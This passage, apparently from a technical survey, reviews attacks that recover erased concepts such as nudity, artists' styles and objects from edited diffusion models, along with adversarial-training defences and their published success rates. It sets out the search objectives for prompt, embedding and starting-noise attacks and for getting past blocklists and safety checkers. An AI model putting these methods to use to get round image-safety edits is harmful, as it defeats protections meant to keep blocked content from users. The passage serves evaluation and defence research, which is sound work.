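An erasure method sets the model's response to inputs the developer listed. In the two-number example, the original model predicts (3, 1) for "parachute", and ESD trains the edited model to predict (−1, 3). A text-side search looks for a different input that still makes the edited model predict something close to (3, 1). Researchers have published such searches since 2023, some over ordinary words and some over the numbers that represent a word. Others have responded by running similar searches during erasure and training the model against the inputs they find.

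### Searching for words

Prompting4Debugging compares the erased model with the original. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the objective of attacks like it as

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_e)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $c_e$ is the concept's name and the search may change only part of the prompt. A solution is a prompt to which the erased model responds as the original model responds to "parachute". It may differ from an ordinary prompt only by a meaningless letter. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, consider the attack impractical because it needs the original model's weights. That is no obstacle for erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, since anyone can download the original. It would rule the attack out if a developer had released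 only the erased version.

UnlearnDiffAtk does without the original model. It uses the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. To classify a picture $x$, a program adds noise to it and checks which caption $c$ gives the lowest average denoising error, written $E(c)$. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{-E(c)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

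Maximizing this probability directly would require computing the error for every competing caption $c_j$. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* derives an upper bound on $1/p(c\,|\,x)$ in which the competing captions appear only in terms that don't depend on $c$, so lowering $E(c)$ is enough to lower the bound. The search requires the erased model's weights and a picture of a parachute, and the goal is to find the words that work best as the picture's caption in that model.

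Ring-A-Bell uses only the text encoder, $f$. It takes pairs of sentences with and without the concept, averages the differences between their text embeddings to get a direction $d$, and looks for a prompt $p$ that minimizes

$$\lVert f(p)-\big(f(p_0)+w\,d\big)\rVert_2^2$$

where $p_0$ is an ordinary prompt and $w$ sets how much of the concept to add. A genetic algorithm does the search by repeatedly recombining and altering the best candidates.

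The text part of MMA-Diffusion also needs only the encoder, but it is designed to evade a blocklist. It searches for a prompt that contains no blocked word and whose text embedding is close to that of a forbidden prompt. A second part alters an input image to get the result past an output checker. Petsiuk and Saenko list MMA-Diffusion among the ways around safety checkers. The text search's objective is poorly suited to an erased model, because a prompt whose embedding exactly matched that of "parachute" would get the same erased response.

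The table shows how well the other three worked against ESD in tests from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that produced the concept, with one image per prompt. There were 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for each other concept.

| Concept erased with ESD | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk |
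|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | 0 | 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Van Gogh's style | 4 | 12 | 26 | 36 |
| Parachute | 6 | 8 | 48 | 60 |
| Church | 16 | 30 | 58 | 68 |
| Nudity | 14 | 26 | 75 | 80 |

Ring-A-Bell, which does not use the erased model, did worst of the three on every concept. A search that can measure the erased model's responses finds many more weaknesses than one that uses only the encoder.

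### Why embeddings give more freedom than words

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 word fragments and stores a vector of 768 numbers for each. A word search can use only those vectors, while an embedding search can give an invented word any vector in the 768-dimensional space. That space includes the vectors of the real fragments, so the best vector can never score worse than the best single fragment on the same objective. It scores better if the inputs that still produce a parachute lie between the fragments' vectors.

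Vectors are also easier to optimize than words. The gradient of the denoising error shows which way to change each of the 768 numbers by a small amount. Words can't be changed in small steps, so a word search has to try substitutions, as Ring-A-Bell does, or optimize a free vector and then replace it with the nearest real word fragment, which loses part of the improvement.

However, an embedding search needs more access, since normally only someone with the weights can pass a learned vector to the encoder.

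### Concept Inversion

Concept Inversion, an attack that Pham and colleagues published in 2023, applies textual inversion to an erased model. It lowers the same denoising error as UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged over several example pictures, but changes a vector instead of words. The hypothetical attacker has the erased model's weights and moderate computing power, knows the erasure method used, and can find pictures of the concept with a search engine. In the experiments, six pictures were enough for an artist's style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object.

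They tested seven methods, all those they knew of by September 19, 2023. Five edit the weights: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute, such as clowns in place of a named actor, while penalizing changes to weights that matter for other images. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, change only the sampling. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased object or person, averaged over ten objects and two actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

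| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, Concept Inversion | Actors, by name | Actors, Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
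| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Concept Inversion raised average recognition of the objects from 9.89% to 57.94% across the seven methods. For the actors, the paper's text reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, but the figures in its table average 65.6% after the attack. These averages include the two sampling methods, which leave the original model's weights unchanged. For the five methods that edit weights, recognition rose from 3.5% to 50.0% for objects and from 1.5% to 62.7% for actors, roughly two thirds of the original model's performance.

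The results varied greatly between objects. With Forget-Me-Not, the attack recovered gas pumps in 80.4% of images, slightly more than the 76.6% in which the original model drew them, but it never recovered a church or an English springer. With UCE, it recovered churches in 82.2% of images and golf balls in 18.6%. Pham and colleagues found that the few models that resisted the attack could also draw poor images from unrelated prompts, so their resistance may reflect general damage more than careful removal of the object.

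For styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's work. The average was 1.31 for pictures that the erased models made from the artist's name and 3.7 after Concept Inversion. For nudity, a detector found an average of 26.2 exposed body parts in 4,703 images from the erased models and 170.9 after the attack, compared with 99.75 for the original model. The count could exceed the original model's because the attack put the learned word in front of every prompt, including prompts that would not otherwise have produced nudity.

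Ordinary textual inversion failed against the two sampling methods, so a developer who tried only that attack would have concluded that both were safe. The team then changed the objective. For negative prompts, it looked for a vector that made the guided prediction with the negative prompt equal to the ordinary guided prediction for the concept. For Safe Latent Diffusion, whose correction depends on earlier steps, it approximated that correction at a few evenly spaced steps. This worked against every setting except the strongest, which sometimes changed the whole subject of the picture.

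Vectors learned on erased models also produced the concept in the original model. Pham and colleagues took this as further evidence that the edits had only changed which inputs produce the concept, and they compared erasure to an input filter. Their interpretation depends on how much of the image the learned vector itself can supply, and testing that requires separate control experiments.

### Rebuilding a concept from several prompts

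In 2024, Petsiuk and Saenko recovered erased concepts from edited models, which they called "inhibited", without any optimization. Their method relies on guidance, which lets a sampler add the effects of some prompts and subtract the effects of others. Let $g(c)$ be the guidance scale times the difference between the model's predictions with and without prompt $c$. For some concepts, $g$ is roughly additive, so the effect of "sports car" is about the effect of "car" plus the effect of "fast".

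They assumed that an erasure changes the model most at the concept's name and less at inputs farther away. If $g^*$ is the original effect and $y_0$ the effect that the developer substitutes, then

$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+\big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c),\qquad \lambda(c)=e^{-|c-c_e|/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the edit fades. At the erased name $\lambda$ is 1 and the original effect is gone. The attack takes a detour through an unrelated concept. To draw a zebra, it adds the effect of a cake shaped like a zebra and subtracts the effect of a cake.

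Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original effects are (3, 1) for "zebra" and (0, 4) for "cake", so a zebra cake gives (3, 5). Suppose also that the developer has replaced the effect of "zebra" with (0, 0). If $\lambda$ is 0.135 for the zebra cake and practically zero for the plain cake, the erased model gives (2.6, 4.3) for the zebra cake and (0, 4) for the plain cake. Subtracting the plain cake leaves (2.6, 0.3), which is close to the original (3, 1) for "zebra". The edit affects the combined prompt less when that prompt is closer to "cake", which is why they used a cake in the shape of a zebra and not a cake next to one.

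The attacks were tested on 15 objects and characters erased with ESD, UCE and Ablating Concepts, using 20 prompts per concept and five random seeds. An image counted as a recovery if its CLIP score for the concept exceeded a given percentile of the original model's scores. The attacks raised the recovery rate several times over, and in some cases raised it from zero. Doubling the training in Ablating Concepts weakened the attacks but did not stop them.

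The additive rule holds only for some concepts, and the exponential decay is an assumption. But the experiment needs only a sampler that accepts several weighted prompts, which some hosted services offer. It doesn't need the original model or the erased model's weights. Because it also uses inputs far from the erased name, Petsiuk and Saenko argue that making a model robust to inputs near the concept will not stop the method, and that a defence would have to change the model's responses to all inputs.

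### Training the erasure against a search

Adversarial training for erasure puts a search inside the erasure procedure. Each round has an inner search and an outer update. The inner search holds the current weights fixed and looks for an embedding that still produces the concept:

$$c_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_c\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent from a picture of the concept. The outer update then changes the weights so that this embedding leads elsewhere:

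$$\min_\theta\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{adv}})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_r)\rVert_2^2+\text{a penalty for changing other concepts}$$

In the first round, the search might find a vector that still produces parachutes although the word "parachute" no longer does. The update redirects that vector, and the next search has to find another. The developer repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Each round can extend the list of erased inputs, but the list remains finite and contains only what the inner search found.

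RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, all from 2024, differ mainly in how thoroughly they search. RECE uses algebra to calculate an embedding for which UCE's edited matrices return nearly what the original matrices returned for the concept. It then erases that embedding with UCE's formula and repeats both steps. AdvUnlearn finds its embeddings by gradient steps through the whole network and usually trains the text encoder rather than the denoising network. STEREO runs Concept Inversion repeatedly to collect embeddings that bring the concept back, then uses all of them to erase the concept.

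A thorough inner search takes a lot of compute, because the error at each step should be an average over many noise samples and noise levels. AdvUnlearn saves time by drawing one new sample per step. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested searches on half-erased models and found that embeddings from a search with ten samples per step produced pictures that matched the concept better than those from a search with one. A less thorough search can therefore lead the outer update to train the model against inputs that were not the main danger.

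The same paper introduced S-GRACE, which reuses a single sample for the whole inner search and adds a term that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept's name. It then trains the text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity with 73.9% of prompts without the added term and 12.7% with it.

The table shows its comparison for nudity, as percentages of successful attacks. FID, the image-quality score from everyday captions, is better when lower.

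| Method | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | FID | Minutes to erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 14.05 | – |
| ESD | 26.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | – | 14.36 | 40 |
| RECE | 13.4 | 64.8 | 65.5 | – | 14.45 | under 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.9 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 57.8 | 15.04 | 1,170 |
| STEREO | 7.8 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 5.6 | 15.70 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | 5.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 59.9 | 15.01 | 4 |

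Word searches are less effective against stronger defences. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 80% against ESD to between 13% and 31% against the three strongest defences. When the erased concept was a parachute, its success rate was 60% against ESD, 40% against RECE and 14% against AdvUnlearn. It failed on all 50 prompts against S-GRACE, though a test that small cannot rule out a true success rate of several percent.

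AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE resisted prompt search best, with the lowest UnlearnDiffAtk scores in the table. Concept Inversion, which searches for an embedding instead, still recovered nudity from both in more than half of attempts. STEREO, which trained against Concept Inversion, reduced that attack's success rate to 5.6%. Vague concepts were also harder to keep erased. With S-GRACE, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 37.6% of prompts for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity.

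### AEGIS and GRACE

Li and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to what the erasure steers away from. They compared the original model's noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words. The prediction for one synonym was nearly the same as for "nudity", while those for the other three words were farther away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for that synonym shifted considerably, but those for the other three changed little. An attack can then use what remains around the centre of the whole group of words.

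AEGIS therefore runs two searches. One looks for an adversarial prompt, as in other adversarial training. The other looks for an embedding $c'$ near the centre of the concept by minimizing

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c')-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e)\rVert_2^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_e)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term keeps $c'$ close to the edited model's current response to the name, and the second keeps it close to the original response. AEGIS then replaces the concept's name with $c'$ in ESD's training target, so the edited model learns to move away from the centre of the concept. Adding this change to older methods also cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate, from 76.1% to 26.1% for ESD and from 64.8% to 5.6% for AdvUnlearn.

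AEGIS protects other concepts by penalizing the squared distance between the new and old weights, which requires no list of concepts to preserve. It applies the penalty only when the penalty's gradient conflicts with that of the erasure loss, and applies it weakly at first so that it does not block the erasure. When Li and colleagues removed this adjustment, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 8.5% to 26.2% and the FID worsened from 17.4 to 19.8.

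| Concept | Method | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID (original model: 16.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 87.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 18.2 |
| Nudity | AEGIS | 12.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 62 | 36 | 42 | 18.7 |
| Van Gogh's style | AEGIS | 36 | 12 | 10 | 17.3 |
| Church | ESD | 70 | 60 | 58 | 21.0 |
| Church | AEGIS | 28 | 6 | 8 | 19.1 |

AEGIS beat ESD on robustness and image quality in every comparison. Its protection was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training set. On that model, Prompting4Debugging recovered the three concepts with 34% to 40% of prompts.

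Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, take another route. Despite the similar name, GRACE is unrelated to S-GRACE and does not train against a search. It leaves the original network frozen and adds small adapters to some of its layers. If $h$ is a layer's ordinary output, the next layer receives

$$h+\eta(t)\,\gamma\,A(h)$$

where $A$ is the adapter, $\gamma$ is close to 1 when $h$ points strongly in directions associated with the concept, and $\eta(t)$ controls when during denoising the correction applies. Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity in 0% of cases, compared with 12% for ESD. A search over embeddings recovered it in 41.5%, compared with 70% for ESD. For a named singer, the two attacks succeeded in 2% and 36% of cases.

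GRACE shows the same gap between words and embeddings as AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE. It also has a more basic problem as a protection for released weights, because setting $\eta(t)$ to zero removes the correction and leaves the original model unchanged.

### What happens to unrelated images

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the model still draws other things, because a model can resist attacks by losing the ability to draw. When the S-GRACE team switched off the term that preserves other concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but the FID (lower is better) rose from 15.0 to 87.3. In Li and colleagues' church experiment, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 6% of the time against both Scissorhands and AEGIS, but Scissorhands had an FID of 68.0, compared with 19.1 for AEGIS.

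The better robust methods worsen FID only slightly. STEREO raised it by 1.65 and AdvUnlearn by about 1. But FID compares generated images with real photographs, so a model can keep a good score while producing quite different images than it did before. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) compared each erased model's images with the original model's images for the same everyday captions. It measured the distance between them with CMMD, where lower is better. STEREO scored 139.5, the next worst method, ESD, scored 13.9, and UCE scored 4.1.

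They were presenting a rival method, which scored 1.4, so they had a reason to stress preservation. But their results also confirm that STEREO resists attacks well. After STEREO erased nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8% of cases and Concept Inversion in 4%, compared with 83% and 20% for their own method. STEREO's robustness to text attacks is the most thoroughly tested, but it also had the largest measured change to ordinary pictures.

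Tests on everyday captions can also miss damage to concepts closely related to the erased one. Chatthee and colleagues give the example that a model that can no longer draw Barack Obama should still draw Will Smith. They found that methods that preserve general image quality often fail on such related concepts. However, they ran their attacks only on nudity, so their comparison doesn't show how much robustly erasing one celebrity harms the model's images of others.

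In their tests, an average UnlearnDiffAtk search took 9.9 minutes against ESD and succeeded 92% of the time. Against STEREO, a search took 14.7 minutes and succeeded 8% of the time. If searches are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need two searches, or about 20 minutes, for at least a 95% chance of success against ESD, and 36 searches, or nearly nine hours, against STEREO. Even the longer attack is a small amount of computing for a determined attacker.

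### Whether the attacks were adapted to the defences

Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion all search against the weights of the model under test, so a defence cannot pass by blocking a fixed list of old prompts. In an adapted attack, the designer also changes the objective based on how the defence works, as Pham and colleagues did for negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The comparisons of RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO, AEGIS and GRACE described above use only existing attacks with their usual objectives.

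Several defences trained on nearly the same objective as the attacks that later tested them. The adversarial prompt search inside AEGIS minimizes the distance that Li and colleagues use to define attacks like Prompting4Debugging. AdvUnlearn's inner search lowers the same denoising error as UnlearnDiffAtk, and STEREO trains on Concept Inversion. Success on those tests shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to other attacks. Li and colleagues' main experiments tested AEGIS only against word searches, so they don't show whether it would resist a learned embedding better than AdvUnlearn did.

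Neither UnlearnDiffAtk nor Concept Inversion is always the stronger attack, so a defence needs to be tested against both. In Chatthee and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from a model protected with DUO, the preference-tuning method, in 47% of cases, and Concept Inversion in 1%. Embeddings allow a better optimum than words, but a particular search may not find it. UnlearnDiffAtk also starts a new search for every prompt, whereas Concept Inversion usually learns one vector and reuses it.

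Attack success rates against the same defence also vary between laboratories. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against STEREO on nudity was 8%, 14% and 31% in three papers. Against AdvUnlearn, it was 21% in the S-GRACE comparison and 65% in Li and colleagues'. A likely reason for the AdvUnlearn gap is that Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, while AdvUnlearn normally trains the text encoder.

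The choice of which component to change matters for open-weight models. S-GRACE and the usual form of AdvUnlearn leave the denoising network untouched, and the original text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a separate public download. Putting it back restores the original model without any search or training. S-GRACE presents the ease of moving its encoder into other models as an advantage, but a recipient can remove the encoder just as easily. Only defences that change the denoising network, such as RECE, STEREO and AEGIS, avoid this problem.

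These comparisons also omit the prompt arithmetic attack, although Petsiuk and Saenko designed it to avoid the region that adversarial training protects. Every inner search described here varies the text input and draws the noise at random, so none of these defences trains against an attacker who chooses the starting noise.

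## Experiments that search for a starting noise or sampling path

Text attacks start from random noise. Someone with the model's weights can instead choose that noise and adjust the latent at any sampling step.

Most erasure methods do little to block attacks that search for a starting noise. ESD trains the model's response to the word "parachute" on latents generated from random noise, and UCE edits only the matrices that process text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Illusion of Forgetting* that prompt attacks search for text close in meaning to the erased concept, and that erasure usually disturbs the model's response to such text too. The starting noise, however, enters the denoising network without passing through the text encoder.

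### Running generation backwards

Diffusion inversion finds a starting noise for a picture that already exists. The simplest version reverses the DDIM steps. The autoencoder turns the picture into its latent $z_0$, and the program then moves up one noise level at a time. It estimates the clean latent $\hat z_0$ as in generation, but adds the predicted noise back at a higher level instead of a lower one:

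$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Suppose the latent is a single number, $z_t=1$, and $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 between the two levels. If the network predicts a noise of 0.5, the estimate of the clean latent is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875, and the noisier latent is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.925. If the network also predicts 0.5 at 0.925, an ordinary denoising step returns exactly to 1. If it predicts 0.6 instead, the step gives 0.953. Such errors add up over many steps. A refined method called Renoise therefore computes each step several times, using the network's prediction at the new latent.

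The prompt matters too. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are the same, so their difference is zero and the guidance scale has no effect. The image depends entirely on the prediction without text, which most erasure methods do not try to change.

### How likely the recovered noise is

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, 2025) applied inversion to nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. Not every method had a model for every concept, and all the models were edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each picture of an erased concept, the team used Renoise and the picture's caption to find a starting noise in the erased model, then ran the model forwards from that noise.

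The average reconstruction had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels or better. At 25 decibels, the typical error in a pixel value is about 14 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture is easy to recognize. Reconstructions of Van Gogh's brushstrokes and the bricks of churches were less accurate than those of parachutes against a plain sky.

Rusanovsky and colleagues did not present this as an attack, since it starts with the very picture that it reproduces. They wanted to know whether the erased model could generate the picture from a reasonably likely noise. For a latent with $n=16{,}384$ numbers, they computed the negative log-likelihood under the distribution from which the sampler normally draws:

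$$\text{NLL}(z_T)=\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2$$

Higher values mean less likely noise. Random draws average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91. The formula depends only on the length of the noise vector, so noise containing the outline of a parachute can score as well as noise with no pattern.

They then compared pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with ordinary photographs that do not show it, $R$:

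$$D(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

EMD, the Earth Mover's Distance, measures how much work it takes to reshape one histogram into another, and $\mathcal N$ stands for random noise. A relative distance of 1 means that noises for the erased concept are as far from random noise as those for ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should move the erased concept's noises much farther from random noise, giving a high relative distance.

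The highest score was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes. Many erased models scored about the same as the original model, and some scored below 1. After EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, erased nudity, the noises for nude pictures averaged 24,400, which is closer to random noise than the average of 24,900 for ordinary photographs.

Rusanovsky and colleagues drew an example to show what a score of 2.49 means. In it, the noises for the erased concept average 25,900, those for photographs 24,900 and random noise 23,200. The first two averages are 2,700 and 1,700 from random noise, a ratio of about 1.6. The square of that ratio is roughly 2.5, so the published scores appear to use squared distances. A hypothetical model whose noises for the erased concept averaged 34,400 would score 43.

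In this example, even the photographs are about 18 standard deviations from random noise. Ordinary sampling would practically never produce either kind of noise, so a low score means the erased model handles parachutes much as it handles other photographs, not that a user is likely to get a parachute by accident.

The team also found at least ten starting noises for each of five pictures per concept. To find each noise, the program takes the latent of an unrelated photograph, adjusts it until the decoder turns it into the wanted picture, and inverts the result. Different photographs lead to different noises because many latents decode to nearly the same image. In one example, the team rebuilt a painting from an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased at 20.0 to 26.4 decibels, depending on the photograph. For one picture, the new noises were on average 152 units from the first one, while two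 random noises are about 181 units apart. Changing the model's response to one of these noises would leave the others in place. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that complete erasure may be intractable.

In another test, they cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled image in a model without churches and regenerated it. The reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels. After they put the squares back in order, a classifier's score for "church" was about 0.0001, down from 0.99, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. A model can therefore partly reproduce an image that it is unlikely to have learned in training. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also uses DDIM inversion to look for what erased models retain.

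### Prompts, embeddings and inverted latents compared

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with text attacks under the same conditions. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, with ESD, UCE and Receler, which combines small adapters with adversarial training. For each category they used 150 combinations of prompt and random seed, and checked for the erased object with an object detector. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the object.

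| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (original model: 96.1) | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

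Receler, whose training covered only text, fully resisted adversarial prompts and partly resisted learned embeddings, but it gave almost no protection against inverted latents.

Embeddings learned on the original model lost much of their effect when moved to the erased one. Small random changes to the example pictures restored some of it, raising the rate from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD. Latents transferred better, especially to UCE, probably because UCE changes how the network processes text but leaves its prediction for an empty prompt nearly unchanged.

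Naming the concept made latent inversion less effective, because the name triggers the erasure edit. All three models reproduced the object in more than 92% of images with the empty prompt, more than 70% with the prompt "image", and more than 50% with the object's own name.

However, the rows of the table measure slightly different abilities. In the prompt and embedding tests, the model draws a new picture from random noise, while in the inversion tests it redraws a picture the attacker already has.

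### Optimizing the starting noise

Li and colleagues' attack, Initial Latent Variable Optimization (IVO), aims to produce new pictures. It inverts a reference picture of the concept and then changes the resulting noise until the erased model responds to it as the original model would. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased ones, the search looks for a noise $z$ that minimizes

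$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z,t,c_e)\rVert_2^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(\hat z_T,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z,t,\varnothing)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term compares the two models' predictions for a prompt that names the concept. It is small when the erased model responds to the name as the original did. The second term makes the same comparison without text, using the inverted reference picture $\hat z_T$, and keeps the search close to the concept's appearance. Li and colleagues compute the first term at one denoising step near the middle. In principle it should cover every step, but optimizing over many steps badly damaged the pictures. The program saves noises that work and tries them again with later prompts.

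The experiments cover eleven erasure methods in all, with ten in the nudity experiment and six in the parachute experiment. The figures are percentages of successful attacks.

| Erasure method | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, IVO | Parachute, UnlearnDiffAtk | Parachute, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82 | 92 | 12 | 100 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 82 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| SPM | 82 | 98 | 82 | 100 |
| UCE | 80 | 94 | – | – |
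| MACE | 66 | 82 | – | – |
| RECE | 76 | 86 | 14 | 62 |
| STEREO | 58 | 86 | – | – |
| EraseFlow | 48 | 72 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 16 | 70 | 20 | 74 |
| SalUn | 8 | 16 | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 59.8 | 79.6 | 49.0 | 87.7 |

For Van Gogh's style, IVO's success rate averaged 91.8% across eight methods, compared with 17.3% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had the highest average of the text attacks in both experiments. Adversarial training against text searches helped much less against IVO. STEREO, which had resisted text searches best in several earlier tests, produced nudity in 86% of IVO's attempts.

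IVO's lead over text attacks is less certain than its success rates, because the text attacks did unusually badly in these experiments. Prompting4Debugging succeeded against ESD on 14% of nudity prompts, although two other groups had measured 75% and 88%. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered parachutes from ESD 12% of the time, compared with 60% in the S-GRACE tests. The choice of prompts also favoured high success rates for nudity, because Li and colleagues kept only those for which the original model had produced ten unsafe images out of ten. Their detector, NudeNet, counted exposed male chests and buttocks as successes.

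SalUn is the exception, with IVO recovering nudity in 16% of attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that SalUn either slightly damaged the model's knowledge of the concept or completely broke the connection to it. But IVO recovered parachutes in 90% of attempts against SalUn. In another group's tests, SalUn's nudity model had an FID of 31.1, compared with 14.0 for the original model (lower is better), so part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

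Li and colleagues also varied the starting point of the search, which helps show how much of the result comes from the reference picture.

| Starting point for recovering nudity | Success rate | Average number of search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 68% | 14.4 |
| Inverted safe picture | 62% | 11.6 |
| Inverted violent picture | 74% | 9.4 |
| Inverted nude picture | 84% | 5.7 |

Starting from a picture of the concept made the search faster and more successful, but searches from random noise still succeeded in about two thirds of attempts. For violence, the search succeeded in 46.7% of attempts from random noise and 66.7% from a violent picture. The finished images also resembled the reference picture less than did images that the original model made from the same noise. This suggests that the erased model supplied much of the content itself, although the original model's predictions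 still guided the search.

The attack works better with the original model as its guide, but it can work without that model. Li and colleagues succeeded in 100% of attempts against AdvUnlearn when they used the original model as the guide, and in 84% when they used an AdvUnlearn model instead. A developer therefore could not prevent this attack by releasing only the erased version.

### Adding an image or steering the path

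Stable Diffusion can also take a picture alongside the prompt and start generating from a noisy version of it. The Recall attack, from *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), optimizes that picture and leaves the prompt unchanged. It needs the erased model and one reference picture, but not the original model or a separate classifier to guide the search.

Recall begins with a mixture of one quarter reference picture and three quarters noise. It encodes the mixture as a latent $z_{\text{adv}}$ and changes it to reduce

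$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{adv},t},t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{ref},t}$ and $z_{\text{adv},t}$ are noisy versions of the reference latent and the adversarial latent. The search therefore looks for an input that the erased model would denoise in the same way as the reference. From time to time, the program also mixes 5% of the reference latent back in.

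Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods. In one nudity experiment, the average success rate was 24.3% for the prompt alone, 27.7% for the prompt with an unoptimized picture, 63.9% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 80.8% for Recall. Recall's rate was at least 59.9% against every method. The small gain from the unoptimized picture shows that most of Recall's improvement over the prompt alone came from optimization. However, the optimized input contains part of the reference picture. The attack can also check its output up to 50 times before it counts as a failure, so the reported rates are for a whole search and not for a single image.

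Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revoking Amnesia*, keep the prompt and the random starting noise but correct the path from noise to image. They worked on Flux.1 [dev], an earlier open-weight model in the FLUX.2 family that predicts a velocity instead of noise. After ESD erased nudity, the model's velocities pointed in noticeably different directions from the original ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.52 and 0.85 depending on the step (1 means identical directions). For Ablating Concepts, the similarity was between 0.85 and 0.99.

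If erasure turns the path away from the concept, an attacker can try to turn it back. At each step, the attack, called RevAm, applies

$$v'=\rho\,\lVert v\rVert\,\big(\cos\phi\;u+\sin\phi\;w\big)$$

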